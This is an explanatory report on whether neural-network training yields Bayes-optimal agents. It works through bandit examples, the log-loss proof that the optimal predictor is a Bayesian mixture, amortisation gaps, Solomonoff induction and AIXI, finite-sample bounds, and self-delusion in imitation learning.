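# Does training produce Bayes-optimal agents, and can AI systems be modelled as if it did?

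## Bayes-optimal behaviour, offline learning and the question that joins them

Most current AI systems go through two stages. First a developer trains a neural network, adjusting its weights (the millions or billions of numbers inside it) until its output scores well on many examples or tasks. Then the developer freezes the weights and deploys the network. Bayesian decision theory describes an ideal reasoner who starts with probabilities for the various ways the world might be, revises them as evidence comes in, and takes the action with the best expected result. Nobody programs a language model to do this, but under certain conditions the best result that training can reach is a network whose outputs match the ideal reasoner's. For this reason, some researchers describe deployed systems as optimal Bayesian agents. Whether this description is justified depends on what "Bayes-optimal" means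 and which kind of learning is in question.

### What a Bayes-optimal policy is

Suppose a gambler can play two slot machines, or "arms", a setup that statisticians call a bandit problem. Arm A always pays 0.5. Arm B pays either 1 on every pull or 0 on every pull, and the gambler doesn't know which. Before the first pull, the gambler gives probability 0.4 to B being the kind that pays 1 and 0.6 to it being the kind that pays 0. These probabilities are the prior, and the gambler's probabilities after seeing some data are the posterior. One pull of B reveals which kind it is, so the posterior gives that kind probability 1. Evidence usually leaves some uncertainty. Under Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of each hypothesis is its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, rescaled so that the posterior probabilities sum to 1.

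*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015), a survey of Bayesian methods for systems that learn from reward, defines a policy as a mapping from past observations to a distribution over actions. A policy therefore covers every history that might arise, as in "pull B; if it pays, pull B again, otherwise pull A". The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, often with later rewards counting for less. If w(ν) is the prior probability of an environment ν, and V(π, ν) is the expected return of policy π in it, then the Bayes-optimal policy is the π that maximises the sum of w(ν) × V(π, ν) over all environments.

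With a single pull, arm A is the better choice because it yields 0.5, while arm B yields 0.4 on average. With two pulls, it is better to start with arm B.

| Policy for two pulls | Return if B pays 1 | Return if B pays 0 | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A, then B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B, then B | 2.0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B, then B if it paid, otherwise A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1 |

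Pulling B first lowers the immediate expected reward by 0.1, but the gambler learns which kind of machine B is, which raises the expected reward of the second pull from 0.5 to 0.7. The Bayes-optimal gambler explores only because of this gain. Designers of learning systems often add a curiosity bonus or an instruction to try a random arm now and then by hand, but this calculation contains neither. As Ghavamzadeh and colleagues put it, the policy selects actions both for the reward they yield and for the information they provide, because the information leads to more reward later.

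How much exploration is worthwhile depends on the time left. In this example, with n pulls to come, trying B first is better when the prior probability that it pays exceeds 1/(n + 1). That threshold is one half for a single pull, one third for two and one eleventh for ten. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that longer horizons generally justify more exploration, and adds that optimal exploration leaves some uncertainty unresolved. A robot cook in an unfamiliar kitchen has reason to open the cupboards, but it gains nothing by inspecting the wall decorations, however little it knows about them.

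A policy can use Bayesian beliefs without being Bayes-optimal. In posterior sampling (also called Thompson sampling), a popular alternative, the agent draws one hypothesis from the posterior, acts as though it were true, and draws again later. The gambler who does this at each pull starts with B only 40 per cent of the time and earns about 1.02 over two pulls, against 1.1 for the Bayes-optimal policy. Both policies use the same beliefs, but the Bayes-optimal one earns more because it plans ahead, taking account of how much the first pull's result will help with the second.

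That planning takes a lot of computation, because the planner has to track the posterior alongside the environment's state and work backwards from the last step through every combination of the two that could arise. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues count up to |S|^t such combinations after t steps in an environment with |S| states, so five states and ten steps already give nearly ten million. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) calls exact Bayesian reinforcement learning computationally intractable, and the literature contains many kinds of approximation, including training a neural network on many sample problems.

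### Two meanings of "offline"

The word "offline" has two meanings in machine learning, and confusing them can lead to errors in arguments about optimal agents.

In the broader use, learning is offline if the weights change only before deployment, wherever the training data comes from. A developer who lets a network play ten million bandit episodes in a simulator and then freezes its weights has trained it offline in this sense, even though the network chose its own pulls. In online learning, the weights keep changing while the system is in use.

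In the narrower sense of "offline", common in reinforcement learning, the learner never acts during training and sees only records of what others did. A plainer name for this is training on logged data. In the two-armed example, if earlier gamblers only ever pulled A, no amount of computation on their records will reveal how often B pays. A learner with a simulator can try B. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026), a review written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, observes that minimising prediction error on such records gives a network no incentive to explore.

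This report uses "offline learning" in the broader sense from here on. The optimal-agent model requires that sense because the theory concerns a network that has finished changing. The broader sense also matches an older usage in planning. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues apply "offline" to algorithms that work out in advance what to do for every possible state and posterior, and "online" to those that plan step by step during use.

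### How a system with fixed weights can adapt

A network with frozen weights can still learn, like a gambler who changes arms after a bad pull, because its memory still changes. The weights fix only the rule by which the network turns its input and memory into an output and a new memory. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, write this rule as (π_t, m_t) = f(x_{t−1}, m_{t−1}). At each step, the fixed function f takes the last observation x and the last memory state m, and returns a prediction or policy π and the next memory state.

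Their simplest illustration is a predictor for a coin of unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the predictor needs to store only two counts, heads and tails. After n tosses, of which h were heads, the Bayesian probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(n + 2). It starts at 1/2, and after two heads and a tail it is 3/5. Heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads lead to the same memory state, because the order carries no information about the bias. The formula stays the same, but its predictions approach the coin's actual bias as the tosses accumulate. The two-armed gambler needs even less memory, with only three states: "B untried", "B pays" and "B does not pay".

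This kind of adaptation, to the input seen so far and with the weights fixed, is called in-context learning. In a transformer, the architecture of most large language models, the text in the context window serves as the memory. A user relies on in-context learning when they show such a model four examples of a task and ask for the fifth.

A developer can train for this ability directly. In memory-based meta-learning, each training cycle clears the network's memory, draws a random task from a distribution, runs the network through an episode of that task, and adjusts the weights to improve the score. The network receives no label for the task. If arm B gives a reward in 40 per cent of the training episodes, then a network that scores well over two pulls has to try B and react to the result, and the 40 per cent acts as its prior. For predictors trained on log-loss, which is minus the logarithm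 of the probability given to the actual outcome, a short proof shows that the best possible predictor is exactly the Bayesian one. Ortega and colleagues describe the Bayesian update in such a network as amortised, because the computation for inference is done during training and the network can then answer directly, without working through the posterior hypothesis by hypothesis.

Memory has to come with a training objective that rewards its use. *Beyond Markovian* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for language model reasoning, gives an example with four candidate answers, all equally likely to be right at test time. A policy that ignores feedback on its earlier attempts settles on one answer and has an expected return of 1/4. A policy that uses the feedback tries another answer after each wrong one and reaches a return of 1, since wrong attempts are not penalised in the example. Both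 policies can have frozen weights, but the first explores only during training, while the second keeps exploring in use.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

The gambler considered two hypotheses, and the coin predictor considered a continuum of biases. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed including every hypothesis that a computer program can express. Solomonoff induction is Bayesian prediction with this set of hypotheses, under a prior that gives a program of length l the weight 2^(−l), so each additional bit halves the weight. Ortega and colleagues illustrate the prior with the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4. The next number could be 5 or 29, since the polynomial t⁴ − 10t³ + 35t² − 49t + 24 gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 29 for t = 1 to 5. Both rules fit the first four numbers, but "add one" has the shorter program in any ordinary programming language, so 5 gets far more probability. For any source that a computer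 could simulate, the predictor's total expected error over an infinite sequence stays below a finite bound, which grows with the length of the shortest description of the source. However, no computer can carry out the calculation exactly.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends the scheme from prediction to action. Its hypotheses are programs that take in an agent's actions and return observations and rewards, again with more weight on shorter programs. At every step, AIXI considers all possible sequences of future actions and observations up to some horizon, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. This is the two-pull calculation in the table above, with all computable environments in place of two kinds of slot machine, and it is likewise uncomputable. AIXI is prominent in writing on AI safety, where several authors use its behaviour to draw conclusions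 about advanced AI systems. AIXI never stops learning, but it learns only by updating its posterior. It has no weights to change and is one fixed policy, a function from histories to actions. In that respect, it resembles a network with memory and frozen weights more closely than a network still in training.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Training produces Bayes-optimal agents" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may have no bearing on the others.

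The mathematics supports the claim that the trained system is Bayes-optimal for its training distribution, but only under certain conditions. For predictors, *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) states that the network must be expressive enough to represent the Bayesian solution (realisability) and that training must fully converge. In practice, both conditions are matters of degree, and how closely real training runs meet them is an empirical question.

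A different claim is that the system performs well in the environment where people use it. Suppose the gambler's network trained on machines of which 40 per cent paid, and its owner installs it in a casino where only 10 per cent do. Trying B first now earns 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65 on average, while pulling A twice earns 1.0. The network is still Bayes-optimal for the distribution it trained on. A very broad prior does not remove the difficulty, since *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that an unlucky choice of prior can make even AIXI misbehave drastically. Even when the prior is right, the policy is optimal only on average. Regret is the shortfall against a stated comparison, in this case the policy of someone who knew the machine. In a casino that matches the training distribution, trying B first has a regret of 0.5 each time B turns out to be worthless.

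A further claim is that the system computes as a Bayesian would, representing hypotheses and their probabilities internally. Optimal behaviour does not establish this. A table with three entries (at the start, B; after a payout, B; after no payout, A) is a complete Bayes-optimal policy for the two-pull problem, yet it contains no probabilities. Whoever drew up the table used the 0.4 to work out its entries. Ortega and colleagues accordingly write of systems that behave "as if" they had a probabilistic model.

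Optimal behaviour does put some constraint on an agent's internal structure. An optimal policy must distinguish any two histories that call for different actions later on, so its memory must hold at least enough information to tell them apart. A summary of the past that is enough for optimal action or prediction is called a sufficient statistic, and the two counts for the coin are an example. Optimal behaviour does not determine how the memory stores this information. Ortega and colleagues note that training does not force a network to find the most compact summary, and that runs from different random starting points can produce different internal structures. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, therefore test behaviour and structure separately. For behaviour, they compare the outputs of a trained network and an exact Bayesian agent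 on the same inputs. For structure, they look for a mapping between the internal states of the two that lets each stand in for the other step by step.

A program that explicitly applies Bayes' rule computes as a Bayesian, but it may still do poorly everywhere if its prior is badly chosen. An agent can also do well without any inference. For example, in a casino where B never pays, an agent that always pulls A does as well as any agent can.

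### The question in two parts

One part of the question is whether the finished system can be modelled as an optimal agent. This would be useful because, if a frozen network is close to Bayes-optimal for a known training distribution, anyone who can work out the optimal policy can forecast what the network will do without examining its weights or internal computation. The forecast requires a description of the training distribution, however. That description takes one line for two slot machines, but for a model trained on a large share of the internet, Genewein and colleagues concede that even the notion of a "task" remains elusive. Modelling the system as AIXI further assumes that the training distribution resembles Solomonoff's prior and that the system plans over its future actions as well as predicting.

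The other part is what we could learn from such a model about the training that produced the system. "Learning" can mean the revision of beliefs within an episode, which the model describes in full, or the adjustment of the weights over training. Genewein and colleagues write that their own theory makes no predictions about the second kind and refers only to the final trained network. One developer might reach the three-entry table by having a network copy an expert's pulls, and another by letting a network lose money through trial and error for a million episodes. The finished policies would be the same, so the optimal-agent model would describe them identically, though the two networks may have made quite different mistakes during training and would have behaved differently if either developer had stopped early.

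## Why the best possible predictor is a Bayesian one

The claim that training leads to Bayesian behaviour rests on a short proof about prediction. Ortega and colleagues gave it for memory-based meta-learning in 2019, and *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* restates it. In training, the network sees a sequence from the drawn task one symbol at a time, assigns a probability to each symbol before seeing it, and is scored by log-loss.

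### The argument, worked with two coins

Suppose a developer has a fair coin and a bent coin that lands heads with probability 0.9. For each training sequence, the developer picks either coin with probability one half, tosses it repeatedly, and has the network estimate the probability of heads before every toss.

Out of 1,000 training sequences, about 427 begin with three heads, roughly 365 of them from the bent coin and 62 from the fair one. About 359 of the 427 continue with a fourth head. The prediction with the lowest log-loss after three heads is that frequency, 359/427 or 0.841. An explicit Bayesian gets the same number. Bayes' rule gives the bent coin a posterior probability of 0.5 × 0.729 / (0.5 × 0.729 + 0.5 × 0.125) = 0.854. The Bayesian then averages the two coins' predictions, weighted by the posterior, to get 0.8536 × 0.9 + 0.1464 × 0.5 = 0.841.

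A network that only fits frequencies ends up with the Bayesian answer because, as Ortega and colleagues put it, the training samples are already filtered by Bayes' rule. Among the sequences that begin with three heads, the fraction that came from the bent coin equals that coin's posterior probability.

The general proof needs some notation. Let w(ν) be the prior probability of task ν, ν(x) the probability that ν produces the sequence x, and π(x) the probability that the predictor gives to x, which is the product of its step-by-step probabilities. With logarithms to base 2, log-loss comes in bits, and its average over tasks and sequences is

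L(π) = Σ_ν w(ν) Σ_x ν(x) × [−log₂ π(x)] = Σ_x ξ(x) × [−log₂ π(x)], where ξ(x) = Σ_ν w(ν) ν(x).

The individual tasks have dropped out of the right-hand side. The loss depends on them only through ξ, the Bayesian mixture. The Gibbs inequality then settles which predictor is best:

L(π) − L(ξ) = Σ_x ξ(x) log₂(ξ(x)/π(x)) ≥ 0, with equality only if π = ξ.

The proof uses the fact that ln z ≤ z − 1, with equality only at z = 1. Setting z = π(x)/ξ(x), multiplying by ξ(x) and summing over the sequences that ξ can produce gives Σ ξ(x) ln(π(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ Σ π(x) − Σ ξ(x). The right-hand side is at most 1 − 1 = 0, so multiplying both sides by −1 gives the inequality. Statisticians call the sum Σ ξ log(ξ/π) the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between ξ and π.

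The mixture is therefore the unique minimiser of log-loss. Dividing its probability for the first t symbols by its probability for the first t − 1 gives its prediction for the next symbol:

ξ(x_t | x_{<t}) = Σ_ν w(ν | x_{<t}) ν(x_t | x_{<t}).

Here x_{<t} is everything seen before step t, and w(ν | x_{<t}) is the posterior. Ortega and colleagues warn against reading "mixture" as a fixed average. A fixed average of the two coins would always give heads a probability of 0.7, whereas the mixture starts at 0.7, rises to 0.841 after three heads, and approaches 0.9 if the coin is bent.

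The choice of loss matters because some losses have no unique best answer. If the developer scored only whether the outcome the model rated more likely came up, 0.6 and 0.99 would be equally good answers after three heads, and training would not favour 0.841 over either. Log-loss and squared error each have a unique best answer at every step, and for squared error it is the posterior mean.

### The price of not knowing the task

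Someone who knew which coin was in play would predict better than the mixture, and a bound on the difference follows from Bayes' rule almost at once. Let μ be the true task. Its posterior after the sequence x is w(μ | x) = w(μ) μ(x)/ξ(x), so the mixture's excess log-loss on x is

log₂(μ(x)/ξ(x)) = log₂(w(μ | x)/w(μ)) ≤ log₂(1/w(μ)),

because a posterior probability cannot exceed 1. The inequality holds for every sequence of every length, and so it also holds for the expected excess.

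With two equally likely coins, the mixture's total regret never exceeds log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit, however many tosses there are. If the coin is bent and the first three tosses are heads, the regret so far is log₂(0.854/0.5), or 0.77 bits. A message identifying the coin would also take one bit. A predictor that always gave heads a probability of 0.7 would lose an average of 0.168 bits per toss against the bent coin, or almost 17 bits over a hundred tosses. The mixture loses the same 0.168 bits on average on the first toss, but less than 1 bit in total.

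Since the total is bounded, the average excess per toss falls in proportion to 1/n. The bound grows slowly with the number of hypotheses, and a thousand equally likely coins would raise it only to about 10 bits. The bound for Solomonoff induction has the same form, and each additional bit of program length raises it by one bit.

All of this assumes that the true task has positive prior weight. Suppose someone tests the network on a coin that lands heads only one time in ten. The posterior settles on the fair coin, the better of two wrong hypotheses, and the mixture keeps losing about 0.53 bits per toss. As in the casino with few paying machines, the network is optimal only for its training distribution.

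### The conditions, and what fails without each

The proof compares the mixture with every possible predictor and assumes that the developer can measure the average loss exactly. In practice, the developer uses gradient descent on a finite sample to search a limited family of networks. Users may then supply inputs unlike any in that sample.

**Realisability.** The family of networks must include one that computes ξ. Suppose the network can store only the latest toss. At best, it gives heads a probability of 0.757 after any head and 0.567 after any tail. It still gives 0.757 after three heads in a row, and because it cannot accumulate evidence, its total regret grows for as long as the tossing continues. Minimising log-loss within such a family yields the member closest to the mixture in KL divergence, which may still differ noticeably from it.

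**Successful optimisation.** Even if the family contains the mixture, gradient descent may stop somewhere else. The Gibbs inequality shows that the mixture minimises average loss, but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. It does imply that a network with nearly the minimum loss predicts much as the mixture does, at least on average, since a network whose average loss is 0.01 bits above the minimum has a KL divergence of exactly 0.01 bits from the mixture.

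**Enough data.** *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) points out that with a finite sample, the developer minimises the loss on that sample, and predicting the sample's own frequencies gives the lowest loss. If the training data is 100 sequences of 20 tosses each, out of over a million possible sequences, a flexible enough network could reach the lowest training loss by memorising those 100 and giving every other sequence a probability of zero. Realisability can make this condition harder to meet, because a network flexible enough to represent a complicated mixture may also be flexible enough to memorise. Whether it learns the mixture or memorises the sample depends on its inductive biases, its built-in leaning towards some solutions over others. The paper acknowledges that these biases matter with finite data but leaves them outside its theory.

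**Test inputs within the support.** The average loss weights each history by how often it occurs in training. A history that never occurs has no weight, so any answer to it is equally optimal. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect a network trained only on sequences of ten tosses to make Bayesian predictions at the eleventh. Ortega and colleagues note that its accuracy from then on depends on how well it generalises, and *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* says that outside the training distribution a network may deviate arbitrarily from the exact Bayesian predictor. The coin that lands heads one time in ten poses a different problem. It produces sequences that the bent and fair coins could also have produced, so the network remains Bayesian but has an unsuitable prior.

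Small networks can come very close to meeting all four conditions, and Mikulik and colleagues trained networks whose predictions match those of exact Bayesian predictors. For larger systems, it is more useful to ask how far they fall short of the conditions.

### The amortisation gap

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* calls this shortfall the amortisation gap and defines it, for a given history, as the KL divergence between the exact mixture's prediction of the next symbol and the network's. After three heads, the mixture gives heads a probability of 0.841. If the network gives 0.80, the gap is about 0.008 bits. The expected gaps over all steps add up to L(π) − L(ξ), the network's average loss above the minimum.

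The gap has three sources, which correspond to the first three conditions above: the network may be too small to represent the mixture, the training sample may differ from the task distribution, and the optimiser may fail to find the best weights. The review lists practical bounds on the gap as an open problem.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out what a small gap guarantees. Suppose the total gap is at most η bits. Averaged over tasks in their training proportions, replacing the mixture with the network then adds at most η to the expected loss, which is as good a result as anyone could ask for. For a single task with prior weight w, however, their bound on the total regret is

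(e/(e − 1)) × (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

For a task that makes up one millionth of the training distribution, log₂(1/w) is about 20 bits. If η is a thousandth of a bit, η/w is 1,000 bits, so the approximation error is much larger than the loss from not knowing the task.

Their construction of a bad case shows that this term is not just an artefact of the proof. They start with a history that one rare task always produces but to which the mixture assigns a probability of one in a million. They leave the predictor exactly Bayesian everywhere else, but replace its next 1,000 predictions after this history with fifty-fifty guesses. Each replacement adds at most one bit of loss, and only in one sequence in a million, so the average loss rises by at most a thousandth of a bit. An average benchmark score would barely change, yet anyone working on the rare task would get a thousand useless predictions.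 The construction shows that a low average loss does not rule out such networks, but not whether gradient descent produces them.

Li and Teng bound the average excess loss when the mix of tasks changes after training, a case between the average task and the worst one. If no task becomes more than C times as common as it was in training, the average excess loss over the ideal predictor for the new mix is at most of order log C + Cη. A developer who cares about a rare family of tasks can give it a fixed share λ of the training sequences. The bound for that family is then of order log(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare it was originally.

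These results come from an October 2026 preprint. Li and Teng state that they used AI tools to develop and draft all the proofs and then checked them. The average-case result is easy to confirm by hand because it needs only the rule that KL divergences add up over steps. The rare-history construction is nearly as simple.

### How much training data is enough

Finite-sample theory specifies how quickly error falls as data grows, rather than assuming "enough data". *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) studies prompts that each contain a small regression problem. A random draw selects a type of task, such as linear functions, and then a particular function of that type. The prompt lists up to p inputs with their noisy outputs, and the network must predict the function's value at a new input. Under squared loss, the best possible prediction is the posterior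 mean of that value.

The expected error of any predictor in this setting is the sum of the Bayes gap and the posterior variance. The Bayes gap is the average squared distance between the network's answer and the posterior mean, which makes it the squared-error counterpart of the amortisation gap. The posterior variance is the error that even the ideal predictor makes, because the prompt doesn't fully determine the function. In the coin example, the ideal estimate of the coin's bias after three heads is 0.841, but the true value is either 0.9 or 0.5. The posterior variance is 0.02, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.14. More tosses can reduce this variance, but training the network further cannot.

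For N training prompts, Wakayama and Suzuki bound the expected Bayes gap, up to constants and logarithmic factors, by

m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N.

Here m is the number of features the network computes from each example, d is the number of input dimensions plus one, and α, which is at most 1, measures how smoothly the ideal answer changes with the examples. A larger m shrinks the first term, the error from limited capacity, but raises the second, the error from limited data. With the best choice of m, the leading term becomes (pN)^(−2α/(d+2α)). If α = 1 and the input is a single number, then d = 2 and four times as much data halves this term. With 17 input dimensions, halving it takes about a thousand times as much data.

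A second theorem shows that the error from not knowing the type of task shrinks exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt, provided that each new example counts, on average, against every wrong type by at least a fixed amount. In the paper's experiments, about three examples were often enough to identify the type.

Wakayama and Suzuki make considerable assumptions. The number of task types is finite and fixed, the examples in a prompt are independent once the function is given, and the inputs and functions are bounded. The test prompts come from the training distribution, though they also show that a shift in the inputs changes the Bayes gap by at most an amount proportional to the size of the shift. Their bound on the Bayes gap covers only a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention, whereas an ordinary transformer learns which parts of its input to attend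 to. They mention concurrent work by Ma and colleagues on the standard form of attention. They also assume, without proving it, that training finds the weights that exactly minimise the training loss.

Wakayama and Suzuki tested a standard transformer with the GPT-2 architecture on a mixture of linear and non-linear regression tasks for which the exact posterior mean can be computed. The Bayes gap generally fell as either N or p rose. A formula of the predicted form, which includes both N and p, accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in the gap, compared with 3 per cent or less for formulas with only one of them. They take this as support for the general form of the bound, but don't claim that it supports the bound's constants or exponents.

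Li and Teng's finite-sample result applies to any family of networks and allows for imperfect optimisation. For squared error, the expected excess, averaged over tasks, is at most the sum of a capacity error, an optimisation error and a term that shrinks exponentially with the number of training sequences. The constants may depend on the training distribution and the sequence length in ways the theorem does not specify. The exponential term therefore does not necessarily make the bound better than Wakayama and Suzuki's, and nobody could use it to work out how many documents a language model needs. For log-loss, the expected gap can be infinite at every finite sample size, because a learned predictor may give probability zero to a possible outcome that did not occur in its sample.

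### From two coins to every computable sequence

The Gibbs argument does not depend on the number of tasks, so a developer could in principle use all computer programs as the tasks. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe doing this by feeding random bits to a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A program of length l is generated with probability 2^(−l), which is its weight in Solomonoff's prior, so the machine's outputs follow Solomonoff's distribution over sequences. By the Gibbs argument, Solomonoff induction is the best possible predictor of these outputs.

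Random programs can be arbitrarily long, run forever or print without end, so the paper caps the program length, running time and output length. The capped distribution is computable and approaches Solomonoff's as the caps rise. Most random programs also print something trivial. A developer would prefer to sample interesting programs more often, and the paper's universality theorem permits this.

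Suppose the developer draws the bits of the program from a distribution Q. The theorem applies if Q is a computable, proper probability distribution that gives every finite string of bits positive probability, and if the probability of the first n bits of any infinite string goes to zero as n grows. The outputs then follow exactly the distribution that some other universal machine would produce from fair coin flips. Skewing the choice of programs therefore amounts to switching to a different programming language, and the result is still a Solomonoff prior.

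The proof constructs the other machine using arithmetic coding, a standard compression method that can turn a stream of fair bits into a stream distributed according to Q and back again. The new machine decodes its fair input bits into a Q-distributed program and runs that program on the original machine. The proof must then show that the new machine is also universal. Because every string has positive probability, every program remains possible, and because the probability of long strings vanishes, the machine never runs out of randomness. (*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* paraphrases the latter condition as finite entropy, but Grau-Moya and colleagues themselves explain that the entropy must be infinite.) Q must also be a proper distribution. If each program of length l has weight 4^(−l) instead, half the total weight disappears with every added bit. On a sequence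 of fair coin flips, the resulting predictor infinitely often gives the symbol that comes next a probability below 1/3, when that probability should settle at 1/2.

For an exact predictor, changing the language adds a fixed penalty of c bits, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. Li and Teng's bound for an approximate predictor also contains the term 4^c × η, where η is the approximation error. A translator of only ten bits would multiply that error by about a million, so knowing that the predictor is "still universal" may be of little use to a developer whose network has a noticeable error.

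The universality theorem is about the data, so conclusions about a trained network still require the earlier conditions. Grau-Moya and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that the network can represent the target and that the learning algorithm can find it. They describe the convergence that follows from these assumptions as tautological.

Realisability fails outright for the full Solomonoff predictor. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a 2018 result by Sterkenburg that no computable approximation can have any of its optimality properties. For any network with fixed weights, someone can write a program that runs a copy of the network and always prints the symbol to which the network gives the lower probability. The network predicts this program's output badly at every step, while Solomonoff induction learns to predict it with a finite total error. Li and Teng's theorem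 implies that the total gap between Solomonoff induction and any such network is infinite over endless sequences. Over sequences of limited length the gap can still be small, and the program has a tiny prior weight because it must contain the whole network, which makes it very long. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a critical survey, questions on broader grounds whether the method is an ideal for machine learning, and concludes that no learning method, Bayesian or otherwise, is universal in the sense that matters for machine learning.

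### Why human text fits the theorem only loosely

Developers train language models on books, web pages and code, not on the outputs of randomly sampled programs. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* nevertheless argues that training on a vast and varied body of text approximates training on a "highly biased but approximately universal distribution", and offers this as perhaps the strongest justification for training language models this way. It also acknowledges that even very large datasets do not cover the outputs of all computable programs and that a transformer with a fixed context window is not universal.

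The analogy fits the theorem's conditions poorly. The theorem allows almost any skew in the choice of programs, as long as every program keeps some probability. There is no evidence that human writing meets this condition, and good reason to doubt it, since people write about a narrow range of things for their own purposes. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that this narrowness is useful in practice, because human text matches the tasks that people want done, whereas the outputs of random programs may give those tasks very little weight. But developers who rely on this match cannot also claim the theorem's guarantee for every computable source.

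The Gibbs argument also applies to text, because it holds for any distribution. If sequences of text come from some fixed distribution, a predictor that minimises log-loss reproduces that distribution. Describing that distribution as a mixture over tasks is a further step, and the mathematics does not determine which description to use. Even the two-coin process can also be described as a single source with no hidden coin, whose probability of heads depends on the tosses so far. Both descriptions give the same predictions, so minimising log-loss gives no reason to choose one over the other. This hardly matters for the coins, since the developer knows how the sequences arose. With text, someone has to propose the hidden tasks before "posterior over tasks" has a definite meaning.

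Xie and colleagues gave an earlier derivation, for language models in particular, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). They modelled the training documents as a mixture of hidden Markov models, which move at random between unobserved states and emit words according to the current state. A long document is coherent because one hidden concept runs through it, so a predictor trained on such documents has to infer the concept to predict the next word. When a user's prompt contains several examples of one task, the same inference identifies what they have in common. If real documents resemble the mixture closely enough, the derivation explains how a model could learn from examples in its prompt without any training on prompts of that kind.

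## From prediction to action: what each kind of training converges to

The Gibbs argument shows what a perfectly trained predictor outputs. An agent's outputs are actions, which affect what it sees next, and a developer may score them by their results instead of by how closely they match recorded actions. The best possible agent therefore depends on both the training data and the score. This section uses the slot-machine gambler as its example. Arm A always pays 0.5. Arm B pays 1 on every pull in 40 per cent of casinos and nothing in the rest. The Bayes-optimal policy is to try B first, then stay with B if it pays and switch to A if it doesn't, which earns 1.1 on average over two pulls.

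### Copying recorded behaviour

Suppose a developer has records of many gamblers and trains a network to predict each gambler's next pull under log-loss. This is imitation learning. Pretraining a language model on human text is the same procedure, if we count each word as an action by its writer. The Gibbs argument gives the optimum directly:

π(a | h) = Σ_d w(d | h) × d(a | h).

Here h is the history so far, d ranges over the kinds of demonstrator, d(a | h) is the probability that a demonstrator of kind d takes action a next, and w(d | h) is the posterior probability that h came from that kind. The network uses payouts only to predict what the demonstrator will do next. The loss has no term for the return, so the network is trained to copy a demonstrator's bad habits as much as the good ones.

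Suppose half the gamblers always pull A and the other half always pull B. The trained network starts with B half the time. It then pulls B again even if B paid nothing, because every gambler in the records who started with B did so. It earns 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 on average, less than the 1.0 it would earn by pulling A twice. More records or a larger network would only bring its average closer to 0.9.

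This figure is the average of what the two kinds of gambler earn. More generally, a perfect copy has the same average return as its demonstrators whenever they have no information that is missing from the network's input, because it then produces the same distribution of histories as they did. Imitation can therefore produce a Bayes-optimal agent, but only if the demonstrators were already Bayes-optimal for the same prior. If the demonstrators had information that the network lacks, the copy can do far worse than they did.

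### When a copy treats its own choices as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why with an example. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the box with the prize. A model trained on records of this expert assigns probability 0.5 to the expert opening the left box. Once it sees the expert open the left box, it predicts the prize with certainty, which is correct as a prediction about the expert.

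Now the developer lets the model choose. It has no information about the boxes, so it samples an action from its own prediction and gets "left". If it then updates as it did in training, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize left | chose left) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1.

The model is now certain that the box it chose holds the prize, although the real probability is still 0.5. It would have been just as certain had it sampled "right". The expert's choice was evidence because the prize's position caused it, but the model's choice was a random draw, independent of the prize's position. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

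Their remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, which causal theory writes as do(a). Observations still count as evidence, but the probability of the agent's own action under each hypothesis drops out of the update. With θ for the hidden arrangement and o for what the agent sees afterwards, the two updates are:

- conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)
- intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

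Before the box opens there is no o, so intervening leaves the probability at 0.5. Opening the box then reveals the truth.

A developer cannot work out the right update from the records alone. Suppose a stagehand always puts the prize in whichever box the player has chosen. The records would look the same, with "left" half the time and a prize every time, but now an agent would be right to feel certain of the prize after making its own choice. Ortega and colleagues stress that calculating the effect of an intervention requires the causal structure, and in this example log-loss on the records is the same for both structures.

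The delusion disappears when the agent can see everything the expert knew, because the action then gives no further information about the hidden arrangement. The paper notes that rich observations often come close to this. For example, a camera image may show which task the robot faces. Text is harder because writers know a great deal that they never write down. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined fast-food assistant that samples the sentence "Cheeseburgers are on the menu" and then treats it as true. Neither the example nor the argument establishes how often trained language models make this mistake.

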